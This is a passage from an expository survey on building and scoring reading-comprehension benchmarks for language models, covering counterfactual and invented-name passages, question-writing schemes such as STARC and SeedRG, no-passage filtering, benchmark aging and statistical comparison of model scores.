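The table seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on memory "rather than truly understanding the text". The models that were best at finding facts in ordinary passages had the lowest counterfactual scores, which poor reading can't easily explain. If the questions have four options, GPT-4o's 12.0% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something must have drawn the model towards a wrong option, most likely the one that is true in the real world.

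The benchmark's selection of hard questions lowers all these scores, but the instructions matter even more. The instructions were to read the passage and choose the most appropriate option, with no guidance on what to do if the passage was false. A model that detected the false statement and chose the true answer would have followed them reasonably well.

### Disbelief and failure to read

People don't always accept what they read. A careful nurse will question a patient's record that lists a dose a hundred times larger than normal. A model that rejects an absurd passage may be showing the same good judgement, but a tester who sees only the wrong answer can't tell this from careless reading.

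In one experiment, Longpre and colleagues replaced answers in the text with answers of the wrong type. One altered passage, for example, said that the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven. When they put a name in place of a date or number, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on. They note that the model may have had good reason to doubt such a text, and that this doubt could even protect it from deliberate misinformation.

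Models can also decline to answer when a passage contradicts memorized facts. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) examined errors on plain statements that contradicted the facts. In 93% of these errors, the model responded that the text did not answer the question. In the other 7%, it gave the real-world answer, such as the euro when the passage said that Germany's currency was the Deutsche Mark. Counting only the memorized answers would have missed most of the effect of the conflict.

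The obvious solution is to tell the model to follow the passage. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to treat the supplied text as the authority and apply the text's rules as given, "even if they seem strange". The prompt also forbids corrections and disclaimers. A model that still gives the real-world answer after such an instruction has either missed the change or failed to set its background knowledge aside, and both are failures if its job is to answer from documents.

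Instructions helped in Basmov and colleagues' experiments, but they did not remove the influence of stored knowledge. Allowing models to refuse can also lead them to treat answerable questions as unanswerable. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of five documents with altered names and told them to refuse if the documents were insufficient. Averaged over four such prompts, OLMo 3.1 32B refused in 97% of the cases where it should have, but it recognized only 41% of the answerable questions as answerable.

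A tester can also ask two questions about the same altered passage in separate conversations, one about what the passage states and one about what is true. If the passage places Tallinn in Latvia, a model that answers "Latvia" to the first question and "Estonia" to the second has used the passage without treating it as true. Answering "Estonia" to both gives no evidence that the model registered the change.

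### Reversing a rule in a ROPES item

The passage about pollinators shows how this works for a causal rule. In the original, plants evolved brightly colored petals to attract animals, and only category B flowers rely on animals to spread their pollen. To reverse the rule, the tester changes "brightly colored" to "dull" and leaves the situation the same. The tester also has to change any other sentence about insects and color, or the paragraph will contradict itself.

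The tester then pairs each version of the background with two separate questions, asking which category is more likely to have brightly colored petals and which is less likely to have them.

| Background | Question | Answer from the passage | Answer from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | More likely to be bright? | B | B |
| Original | Less likely to be bright? | A | A |
| Reversed | More likely to be bright? | A | B |
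| Reversed | Less likely to be bright? | B | A |

A model that follows the passage gets all four questions right. One that relies on biology gets the two original questions right and both reversed ones wrong. A model that always answers "B" also gets two right, but not the same two, so which questions a model gets right is more useful to know than how many. Guessing would get all four right once in 16 attempts on average, so a tester would need many such rules to draw a conclusion about a model.

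Gardner and colleagues made the same kind of edit to a passage about gibberellins, hormones that make plants grow, so that the hormones stopped growth instead. But they report a single score for all their ROPES edits, which doesn't show how the model handled reversed rules.

Newer models also seem to have more trouble with text that contradicts their background knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% on questions about causes when the text agreed with that knowledge. The paper describes the counterfactual scenarios as more challenging. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports that models missed changes to well-known literary passages and gave the familiar interpretation.

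### Passages about invented things

Basmov and colleagues argue that counterfactual passages are a poor way to measure comprehension, because the scores mix reading ability with the model's reaction to a conflict. They recommend invented names, which give the model nothing to agree or disagree with. To compare the approaches, they took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory and wrote three versions of each passage:

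- Supported: Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.
- Contradicting: Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights.
- Imaginary: The Zogloxians fought for women's rights.

They tested two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all released in 2023. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the supported and imaginary passages. On the contradicting passages, GPT-3.5 fell below an F1 of 70%. GPT-4 did too with one prompt but was practically unaffected with another, so a counterfactual score can depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

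Then Basmov and colleagues made the sentences negative ("did not fight") or hypothetical ("might have fought", or "would have fought" if something else had been true). The question was still what the Zogloxians fought for, but the correct response was now that the text doesn't answer it. Most models recognized plain negation, but all did much worse on the hypothetical sentences. In about 95% of ChatGPT's errors, it answered "women's rights" as though the sentence were a plain statement.

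Stored knowledge made these errors more common when the hypothetical statement was true. For example, models told that Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights were even more likely to give that answer. When the statement was false, most models more often declined to answer. This raised their scores, but they apparently declined because the statement contradicted their stored knowledge, not because they interpreted "might" correctly.

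The correct answer to some of these items is debatable. Asking what the Zogloxians fought for assumes that they fought for something, so a cooperative reader might give the only cause the text mentions. Each condition had 50 items, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The drop on hypothetical sentences is probably real, because it was large and appeared in every model, but its exact size is uncertain.

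No one appears to have rerun these 50 items on current models. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) reports a related error. "John was walking home" doesn't establish that John got there, but models judged the outcome of such unfinished actions correctly only 18% of the time, compared with 71% for people. Here too, the models seem to have overlooked a verb form that leaves the outcome open.

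### A larger test from 2026

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) used invented names on a much larger scale. It started with the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. An AI system drafted 12 questions and answers about each, and people had to correct almost half of them. A program then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers to make ten fictional versions of every article. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent, for example by making the numbers of dead and injured add up to the stated total.

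| Model | Real articles (%) | Fictional versions (%) | Wrong answers on fictional versions that matched the real article (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 3.2 |

Claude's 3.4-point drop raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%, a factor of about 1.8. The drop was larger on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers, where all nine models in the study lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

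The last column shows that the models' wrong answers matched the original ones at most 3.2% of the time. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models recognized the article and recited what they remembered, because the answers would then have matched often. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar content helps a model reason in some way they can't yet identify.

Unfamiliar names may also make a text harder to follow. But on reasoning questions that had the same answer in the real and fictional versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the fictional text, so the names alone probably don't explain the whole drop. Memory may have helped the models confirm the right answer in the real articles, even if they also worked it out from the text. Mistakes in the fictional answer keys could produce the same pattern, although people reviewed the templates.

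Mixing real and invented details lowered accuracy more than inventing everything did. For the three models charted in the paper's main text, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details approached half, then partly recovered as the article became entirely fictional. A half-altered article about the Apollo program still triggers the model's memory of the real one while contradicting it. A tester who wants to avoid conflicts with memory should therefore replace every recognizable detail.

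*SynthWorlds* (2025) uses a similar pair of real and fictional worlds to define what it calls the knowledge advantage:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

It calculates this once with the model relying on memory alone and once with access to documents. The second figure measures how much stored knowledge still helps when the model can look everything up. In MemoReason, where the model always has the article, the corresponding figure for Claude is 3.4 points.

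### Invented names and real rules

Invented names stop a model from using what it knows about particular people and places, but it can still use its general knowledge. MemoReason's rules kept ages and dates within realistic limits, so knowledge of how long people live and which events come first was still useful.

This matters for ROPES, because its situations are already fictional, and calling John's category B flowers "zelvic flowers" would change nothing. To remove the advantage of knowing the rule about bright petals, the tester has to invent the rule as well:

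> Drins gather on flowers that contain a lot of tavin and avoid those that contain little. Category A flowers spread their pollen by wind. Category B flowers rely on drins.

A reader of this text who is asked which category probably contains more tavin should answer B. A reader who sees only the last two sentences can't tell whether drins like tavin. In about half of the invented rules, the creatures should avoid the substance. Otherwise, a model might do well by always answering as if animals are attracted to whatever the question mentions. Unlike the reversed rule about petals, the rule about drins doesn't conflict with the model's background knowledge.

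The method doesn't work well for MC-TACO. If Gerald Ratner became Orvel Zant, chairman of Quessel, a model would still expect his speech to last 30 minutes or an hour. New names would help only with items like the one about Dürer's death, where the model may remember the date. If the tester also invented the activity and asked how long the chairman "brelled", the passage would have to give the answer, and the item would no longer test common sense. Contrast sets suit MC-TACO better, because they still require common sense but change the case the model has to apply it to.

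## Writing questions that need the passage

Designers have to replace questions like the one about Tallinn, which readers can answer without the story, because tests with altered passages can't fix them. There are five main ways to write questions that need the passage, and each has a drawback.

| Method | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong options tied to the text | Skilled writers and several rounds of revision | Some readers already know the right answer |
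| Labels for the knowledge each question needs | Checking the labels | Labels show where the weak questions are but don't fix them |
| Texts newer than the model's training | Constant replacement | New articles repeat old facts |
| Invented content | Checking that the text makes sense and supports the answer | Real events show through the new names |
| Filtering out questions that models answer without the passage | Lost questions and extra checks on the rest | Questions with wrong answer keys survive |

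### Wrong options tied to the text

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, give each of a question's four options a fixed relation to the passage. Writers mark a critical span, the stretch of text that a reader has to understand to answer, and a distractor span somewhere else. For the question "Why did Marta get home so late?", the options might be:

| Option | Relation to the passage | Example |
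|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, and usually worded differently from the critical span | The boat she was meeting did not arrive on time |
| B | A misreading of the critical span | She reached the harbour three hours late |
| C | Based on the distractor span | She was waiting for her bread to bake |
| D | Plausible, but with no support in the passage | She stopped for dinner with friends |

A model that chooses B has probably found the right sentence but misunderstood it, while one that chooses D shows no sign of having used the passage. Under the rules, writers should also keep the options similar in length, avoid wording that makes one stand out, and avoid making B the opposite of A.

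Berzak and colleagues used this scheme for OneStopQA, which has 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from Guardian articles. They compared it with RACE by training RoBERTa on different parts of the items.

| What RoBERTa received | RACE (%) | OneStopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Question and options | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| Options only | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Passage and options | 60.8 | 68.8 |
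| Everything except the critical span | – | 41.1 |

Corrected for guessing, the no-passage score is about 29% on RACE and 16% on OneStopQA. People also guessed correctly less often on OneStopQA, about 32% of the time compared with 39% on RACE. Unclear questions don't explain the lower scores, since three judges unanimously found that 18.3% of a sample of RACE questions had no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA.

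Removing the critical span brought RoBERTa's score to within 4 points of its no-passage score, which confirms that the writers had marked the right text. A weakness of the scheme is that RoBERTa, given the passage but no question, did better on OneStopQA than on RACE. Berzak and colleagues think this is because the correct option always states something that the passage says or directly implies, so a model can look for the option that the passage best supports.

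A second person reviewed every question, and then 96 online participants per article guessed the answers before reading each paragraph and answered again afterwards. The writers revised questions that more than 60% of participants guessed correctly, which is a lenient limit when chance is 25%. They also revised wrong options that more than 30% chose after reading.

Even so, readers hardly need the passage to answer one of the paper's own examples. The question is about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs, and readers can guess the correct option, "Regulating international policy on drugs", from the convention's name.

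One remedy is to include a wrong option that background knowledge favours. Most questions in *New News* (2025), a small set of invented but plausible news items, have an option that someone who hadn't seen the news would probably choose. For the question about Marta's loaves, that option would be "they turned into bread". The expected answer should still be correct in some questions, or a model could learn to avoid it. Almost everything in *New News* was written by hand because questions by OpenAI's models often contained hidden cues to the answer.

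### Labels for the knowledge each question needs

A designer may want some questions that depend on common sense and others that don't. For *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (2020), Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues asked writers for nine types of question about each of 800 texts. The resulting dataset, QuAIL, has about 15,000 questions. The types fall into three groups, illustrated here with a story in which a hunter shoots his companion Ranur after a beast bites him.

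| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text gives the answer | Facts, order of events, identity of characters | What colour was the beast's fur? |
| World knowledge makes one answer likelier | Causes, qualities, beliefs, what happens next, how long events last | How soon did Ranur die? |
| Neither is enough | Unanswerable questions | What happened to Ranur's body? |

Causes are a borderline type, since the text sometimes states them. Every question also has the option "not enough information to answer the question".

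The labels show differences that an overall average would not. BERT got 55.9% of all the questions right, but 63.8% of those about how long events last and only 46.2% of those about the identity of characters. It did better where general expectations help than where it had to keep track of who did what. BERT scored highest on questions about causes, at 67.1%. But a simple rule that usually picked the longest option got 46.8% of those questions right, so part of BERT's success on them may have come from option length.

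A set of nine questions cost only $2.50 to write, but getting the question types right was difficult. Rogers and colleagues checked 180 questions from each of two procedures. When software required certain keywords for each type, 6.7% of questions were the wrong type and 16.7% had faulty answers, usually because more than one was correct. When students edited the questions instead, 11.7% were the wrong type and 11.1% had faulty answers.

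Mixing the groups also confused people. Rogers and colleagues measured agreement between two volunteers and the question writers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On unanswerable questions, agreement was 0.25 when all the types appeared together but 0.83 when the world-knowledge questions were left out. The volunteers seemed unwilling to guess when they saw the full mix, and treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable too. A designer should therefore present the groups separately, or tell readers when to make a reasonable guess.

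### Texts newer than the model

A model can't have memorised an article published after its training ended. *OKBench* collects news from the previous 24 hours and has GPT-4.1 write five multiple-choice questions about each article, then check each question for vague wording and for phrases such as "according to the article". One day's set of 2,350 questions cost $4.21.

The annotators got 10 of 100 questions right before reading the articles, which may make this approach look more effective than it is. Their score isn't comparable with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because their form also offered "I do not know" as an answer. Without the articles, language models scored between 27% and 60%. GPT-4o scored highest at 60.0%, or about 47% after correction for guessing, and it scored 96.6% with the articles.

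News articles contain many old facts, which helps explain these scores. One question was about when Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was in 1957. Others were about stories that had been in the news for months. When reviewers checked 200 questions, they found that 92% were clear, but only 66% were both clear and about new information. The second figure is rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as new.

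*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) takes more care over what each question asks. It uses questions that each cover only a single fact extracted from an article, and keeps them separate from general questions on the same theme. This still doesn't rule out that earlier news foreshadowed some of the events.

Even new material can be predictable. In *Beyond Facts*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models viewers' comments about films and songs released at least six months after the models' training data ended. One question was whether viewers of a film talked most about its actors, story, visuals or sound. When the researchers removed the comments and left only basic information such as the cast and plot, all six models still beat random guessing. The models could draw on general knowledge of films and audiences, so a benchmark made from new texts needs a no-passage test as much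 as any other.

### Invented content

Software can now produce texts with invented names in bulk. *SynthWorlds* cost $372 in model fees for 6,290 documents and 1,200 questions, each in one version with real names and one with invented names. About half of that paid for checking whether the invented pages were still recognisable. A model was told that the names had been changed and asked to identify each page's real subject, and every page it recognised was removed.

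New names alone may not be enough to make a question depend on the passage. *NeoQA* (2025), a set of questions about fictional news, warns that a model asked to invent events may retell real ones with different names. It therefore builds each story one event at a time, choosing each from several mutually exclusive developments, so that the story moves away from real events.

Another approach converts an existing benchmark. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, do this with a method called SeedRG. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for documents and giving them to a model with the question.) SeedRG has four steps:

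1. **Extract the reasoning structure.** A model turns the question and its passage into graphs of names and the relations between them. For a question about the nationality of a band's lead singer, the chain runs from the band to the singer to the nationality.
2. **Replace the names by type.** A band becomes another band and a city another city, with the same changes in the question, passage and answer. In one item, the Hurlingham Reggae Band became Mellow Vibes Harmony, and its singer went from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh.
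3. **Check the structure.** The model extracts the graphs again, and the software discards the item if their structure has changed.
4. **Try the question without the passage.** A model answers three times. If any reply contains the correct answer, the software rejects the item and tries different names.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write new versions of questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require facts from more than one document, and QASC, a set of science questions. They then tested GPT-5 on 74 questions for HotpotQA, 70 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 100 for QASC. The last column below shows the gain from providing the passage, divided by the share of questions GPT-5 missed without it.

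| Benchmark | Version | Without passage (%) | With correct passage (%) | Gain as a share of missed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original | 50.0 | 83.8 | 68 |
| HotpotQA | New | 1.4 | 43.2 | 42 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Original | 62.9 | 82.9 | 54 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | New | 11.4 | 57.1 | 52 |
| QASC | Original | 75.0 | 93.0 | 72 |
| QASC | New | 14.0 | 85.0 | 83 |

SeedRG removed most of the questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory. Simply asking a model to write new questions that need their passages worked less well. GPT-5 answered 19% to 39% of these questions without the passage. One was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

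### Why GPT-5 did worse with the passage

Liu and colleagues judge a benchmark by accuracy without the passage, which should be low, and by the passage gain, which should be high. Adding the two gives accuracy with the correct passage, which for GPT-5 fell from 83.8% (50.0 + 33.8) on the original HotpotQA questions to 43.2% (1.4 + 41.8) on the new ones.

Part of GPT-5's score on the old questions surely came from what it already knew. If that fully explains its lower scores on the new questions, it should do about as well on them as on the old questions it couldn't answer from memory. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 52% on the new questions and 54% on those old ones, and on QASC it did better on the new ones. Memory is therefore enough to explain the lower scores on these two benchmarks.

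Memory explains only part of the fall on HotpotQA. At its old rate, GPT-5 would have scored about 68% on the new questions, so memory accounts for roughly 16 points of the 41-point fall and leaves about 25 unexplained. Because there are so few questions, the margin of error on those 25 points is around ±19. Rates also fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 87% to 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 73% to 49%, but both models answered the same questions, so the same flaws in the questions would have affected them too.

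Unfamiliar names probably don't explain the rest. In *SynthWorlds*, models that received the correct documents did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Tighidet and colleagues did find that unfamiliar names lowered scores, but by at most 8.1 points, even on the reasoning questions whose answers changed.

Faulty items are a more likely explanation. Replacing names throughout a text can leave an old name in one sentence or break the link between a person and a nickname. The graph check compares structure, so it could miss a passage that no longer supports its answer. The same small model wrote the items and extracted the graphs, and Liu and colleagues don't report having people check the finished questions. Given the passage, GPT-5 missed only 42 of the new HotpotQA questions, so a few careful readers could check them in an afternoon. If the readers agreed with the answer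 key, the questions would be sound but hard.

### What filtering leaves behind

SeedRG's last step filters out questions that a model can answer without the passage, and designers can apply the same filter to questions that people wrote. The filter takes little effort to run, but it can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. It keeps the questions a model gets wrong, which include both good questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer and questions where its correct answer doesn't match the key.

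Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys that no model would match. If a filter removes half of the 980 sound questions, 490 of them remain along with all 20 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 2% to about 4%. If it removes 90% of the sound questions, 98 remain and the bad share is about 17%. Heavy filtering therefore needs a separate check of the answers. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions with images, kept only 3,466 of 68,214 questions after filtering for difficulty against four models. It relied on the exams' answer keys and on human checks to establish that the questions were valid.

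Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured such effects with 18 models. Their method runs simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each question and removes the questions they repeatedly get right. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs like SNLI's, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for chance.

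Five people had labelled each MNLI pair, and they had agreed less about the pairs that remained when a stronger model did the filtering. Some of these pairs were probably difficult, but others may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering also lowered the filtering model's scores more than other models' scores. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which would spread that disadvantage among them but wouldn't remove the ambiguous pairs.

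These filters were applied to complete items, so they removed questions for being easy. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this can remove skills from a test that should cover them, because one model already has those skills. A designer who wants questions to need the passage should remove only those that models answer correctly without it. A question that no model gets right without the passage is a good reading question, even if every model gets it right with the passage.

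The number of attempts also affects which questions remain. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly without the passage on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a question remains after three attempts with probability (1 − *p*)³. A question that the model gets right half the time remains 12.5% of the time, while one that it gets right a fifth of the time remains 51% of the time. Background knowledge also varies between models. Claude still answered 13.5% of the new HotpotQA questions without the passage, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5.

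Filtering can create a new artifact. If a model tends to guess "no" on yes/no questions, the filter will reject most of the questions whose answer is "no", leaving mostly those whose answer is "yes". A program that always answers "yes" would then do very well. Designers should rebalance the answers after filtering, or leave two-choice questions out of the filter and compare the model's accuracy on them as a group with chance.

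### How benchmarks age

A question that needs its passage today may not need it next year. Liu and colleagues call this benchmark aging. Its causes are contamination and the greater world knowledge of newer models.

Even a carefully designed benchmark can become less effective over time. MuSiQue (2021) was designed so that models couldn't answer its questions without the text, but *SynthWorlds* notes that Llama 3.3 70B now gets an F1 of more than 26% without any documents. Models do better without the documents on HotpotQA. *LastingBench* (2025) reports exact-match scores of up to 41%, and GPT-5 reached 50% in Liu and colleagues' sample. The two tests may have used different questions and scoring, so the increase is only weak evidence that HotpotQA has become less effective over time.

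*How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) offers stronger evidence by comparing models trained on earlier and later data. Accuracy on factual questions rose by up to 102% with later data, while scores on general reasoning tests rose by only 6.7%. Better reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

News questions should be the first to become answerable without the passage, because other websites repeat the same facts and the next models train on them. Facts about an invented world appear only in the benchmark and its copies, so keeping the texts private keeps those questions useful for longer. Automatic methods make it practical to replace both kinds. Guo and colleagues can add new films and songs without human labelling, and when they checked the automatic labels on 1,000 comments, 95% agreed with people's judgements.

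### A build sequence

A designer could combine these methods in the following order:

1. Write down what the passage must supply and what the reader must bring.
2. Choose texts to match. Invented content suits a test of reading without factual knowledge, and recent documents suit a test of realistic work. For common sense, choose stories whose details change the expected answer.
3. Write each question with its critical span, its type and three wrong options, including in some questions the answer that a reader would expect without the passage.
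4. Give the questions to several strong models without the passages, more than once and with the options in random order. Rewrite the ones they answer reliably, and delete only those that nobody can fix.
5. Have people who didn't write the questions answer them with the passage. Remove any with a wrong key or more than one defensible answer.
6. Delete the critical spans and run the models again. Accuracy should fall close to the no-passage level. If it doesn't, another part of the passage gives the answer away.
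7. Keep some of the texts and questions private, repeat the no-passage test with each new generation of models, and replace the questions that no longer need their passages.

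## Reporting and comparing scores

A benchmark whose questions need their passages can still mislead people if its report gives only an average score. If model A scored 80%, the average doesn't show how many of its correct answers came from background knowledge. The table below lists what a report should contain, with entries for an invented benchmark and two invented models.

| What to report | Example |
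|---|---|
| The aim: what the passage supplies and what the reader brings | Each article supplies the particular facts. Some questions also need everyday knowledge. |
| Answer format and chance level | Short free responses, which a model can hardly ever guess |
| Number of questions and passages | 1,000 questions about 250 articles |
| Accuracy with and without the passage | Model A: 80% and 60%. Model B: 78% and 30%. |
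| Answers gained and lost with the passage | Model A: 200 gained, none lost. Model B: 480 gained, none lost. |
| Uncertainty | About ±3 points with the passage and ±4 without |
| Accuracy with the passage, by knowledge needed | Article alone (600 questions): A 84%, B 85%. Article and everyday knowledge (400): A 74%, B 67.5%. |

In the last row, the two models score about the same on questions the article answers directly, but A scores higher on questions that require the reader to add something the article doesn't state. The two averages don't show this difference.

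Papers need to report the no-passage score for every model and every kind of question. *LongBench v2* (2024), a test on long documents, reports that most models scored 25% to 30% without the documents, about the same as guessing. But they did better on two of the six kinds of task, probably because they had seen some of the documents, novels or code in training. The score also varies between benchmarks of the same type. In *LastingBench*, four Qwen models from Alibaba answered 26% to 28% of HotpotQA questions correctly without the passages, but only 7% to 12% of MuSiQue questions.

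Splitting results by the knowledge required means labeling the questions first. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides rubrics for rating each question from 0 to 5 on 18 demands. One of these is verbal comprehension, and five are kinds of knowledge, such as everyday knowledge and the formal sciences. A language model can apply the rubrics to thousands of questions. The labels don't show whether a model needed the passage, so a report should also give the model's score without the passage for each group of questions.

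### How much a score could vary by chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions its designers could have asked. As with ROPES, the margin of error is wider when questions share a passage. Miller measured how much wider on two reading benchmarks, using models from Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Average questions per passage | Standard error if questions were independent (points) | Standard error allowing for shared passages (points) |
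|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE, high school part | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, the 95% margin grows from about ±0.9 points to ±2.6. If every passage had the same number of questions, these figures would imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between answers about the same passage on DROP, but only 0.1 on RACE. The margins in the example report are based on a correlation of 0.2. A real report should use a correlation calculated from its own data, since it differs so much between benchmarks.

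Two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends calculating the margin of error from the difference on each question, which cancels some of the shared variation. With 1,000 independent questions, the margin on A's 2-point lead over B would be ±3.6 points if calculated from the two averages alone. It would be about ±2.5 points if calculated from the differences on each question, assuming the models' results correlated at 0.5. Either way, A's lead could be due to chance. Miller estimates that it takes about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

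Some of the variation comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces this variation. In Miller's example, four attempts per question halve the variance of the score, but even unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is a poor substitute because it can change the expected score. In another of the paper's examples, it raises that score from 67% to 75%.

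Leaderboards often rank models on differences too small to support a ranking. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for testing whether such differences are significant, re-analyses one public comparison of models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Comparing model A with model B

The passage adds 48 points to B's score and only 20 to A's, but A had less room to improve. It missed 400 questions without the passage, while B missed 700. Dividing each gain by the share of questions the model missed, as in the comparison of GPT-5's scores on old and new questions, gives the share it recovered:

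A: (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 50%

B: (78 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 69%

This calculation assumes that neither model loses a correct answer when it receives the passage. If A had lost 50 correct answers this way, it would have had to recover 250 of its 400 missed questions to reach 80%, and its share would be 62.5%.

Even if no answers were lost, B's higher share doesn't prove that it reads better, because the two percentages are based on different questions. A's 400 questions are the ones it couldn't answer from background knowledge. They may concern obscure subjects or require careful reading, such as counting the obstacles mentioned in a long report. B's 700 questions probably include many easier ones that A answered from background knowledge.

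Two equally good readers could produce exactly these scores. Suppose A knows everything that B knows, and 300 answers besides:

| Questions | Number | A correct with passage | B correct with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models know the answer | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Only A knows the answer | 300 | 300 | 280 |
| Neither model knows the answer | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 780 |

Both models get half of the last 400 questions right. B's share is higher, at 69%, because it also includes the 300 questions that only A knew, which B found easy once it had the articles. But the same totals are also consistent with B getting anywhere from 180 to all of the last 400 right, so B could be a slightly worse reader than A or a far better one.

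A tester who has each model's answers to individual questions can narrow this down by comparing the models on the same articles, using only the questions that neither could answer without the passage. If B got 240 of the 400 right and A got 200, B's lead would be 10 points. The margin of error would be about ±6 points if the questions were independent and the models disagreed on 40% of them.

This shared subset could be much smaller than 400 questions. If A and B knew entirely different things, only 100 would remain, and adding a third model could shrink the subset further. Removing correctly answered questions also leaves a higher proportion of wrong answer keys than in the full benchmark.

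Guessing can also inflate scores on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that ignored the passage and guessed again would appear to recover a quarter of the questions it had missed without the passage. The tester should therefore use several no-passage runs to choose the subset of missed questions, and compare the results with chance. Finding out how A treats an article about something it already knows requires a separate test with altered passages.

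### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators provide this kind of evidence. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. They then used GPT-4o mini to screen out papers that did not fit the review's criteria, which left 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 by hand. An expert answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

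The review found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The experts also counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, so the 53.4% is not the share of benchmarks that are valid.

The percentages are approximate. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Still, statistical testing was so uncommon that moderate errors in the experts' labels would not change the overall finding. The review covers benchmarks of every kind. Its search of the language-processing conferences begins in 2020, so it omits SQuAD, RACE, MC-TACO and ROPES. It also omits benchmarks that companies released without submitting to a conference.

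### When to adjust for knowledge

Some benchmarks require world knowledge that they are not meant to measure. Bean and colleagues advise testing models on that knowledge directly, then adjusting the scores so that models don't lose marks for lacking it. The question about Tallinn has the opposite problem, because a model can earn the mark from what it already knows instead of from reading the passage.

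The question about the shortest touchdown suits such an adjustment because it requires knowing what "RB" means. If a model gets the question wrong, the tester can ask it separately what "RB" means. If it gets that wrong too, it may still have read the passage well, so it makes sense to leave the question out of its reading score.

The adjustment is sound only if the separate question tests the same fact that the reader needs. A general trivia score isn't enough, because a model can answer many history questions correctly and no football questions. The designer must also have decided beforehand that the benchmark isn't meant to measure that knowledge. Adjusting MC-TACO for common sense about time, for example, would remove the ability it was built to measure.

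A model may also be able to state a fact when asked but fail to use it while reading. It might correctly explain what three hours in an oven does to bread, yet read a story in which Marta leaves her loaves in that long and not conclude that they burned. In Kintsch's theory, using that knowledge to understand the story is part of comprehension, so the mistake should count as a reading error.

If the tester drops different questions for different models, the scores cover different questions, as they did for A and B. The tester should compare the models only on questions for which they all have the required knowledge.

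Supplying the background knowledge is often simpler. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues use as an example, was meant to test reasoning rather than arithmetic, so its creators gave their model a calculator. Similarly, a reading benchmark can add a short glossary to the passage, provided that every model receives it.

Statistically adjusting scores for each model's overall knowledge is riskier. A tester might predict reading scores from scores on a knowledge test and treat the difference between actual and predicted scores as reading ability. But training on more text may both give a model more facts and make it a better reader. The adjustment would then remove some of the reading ability along with the knowledge.

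### Can statistics separate reading from knowledge?

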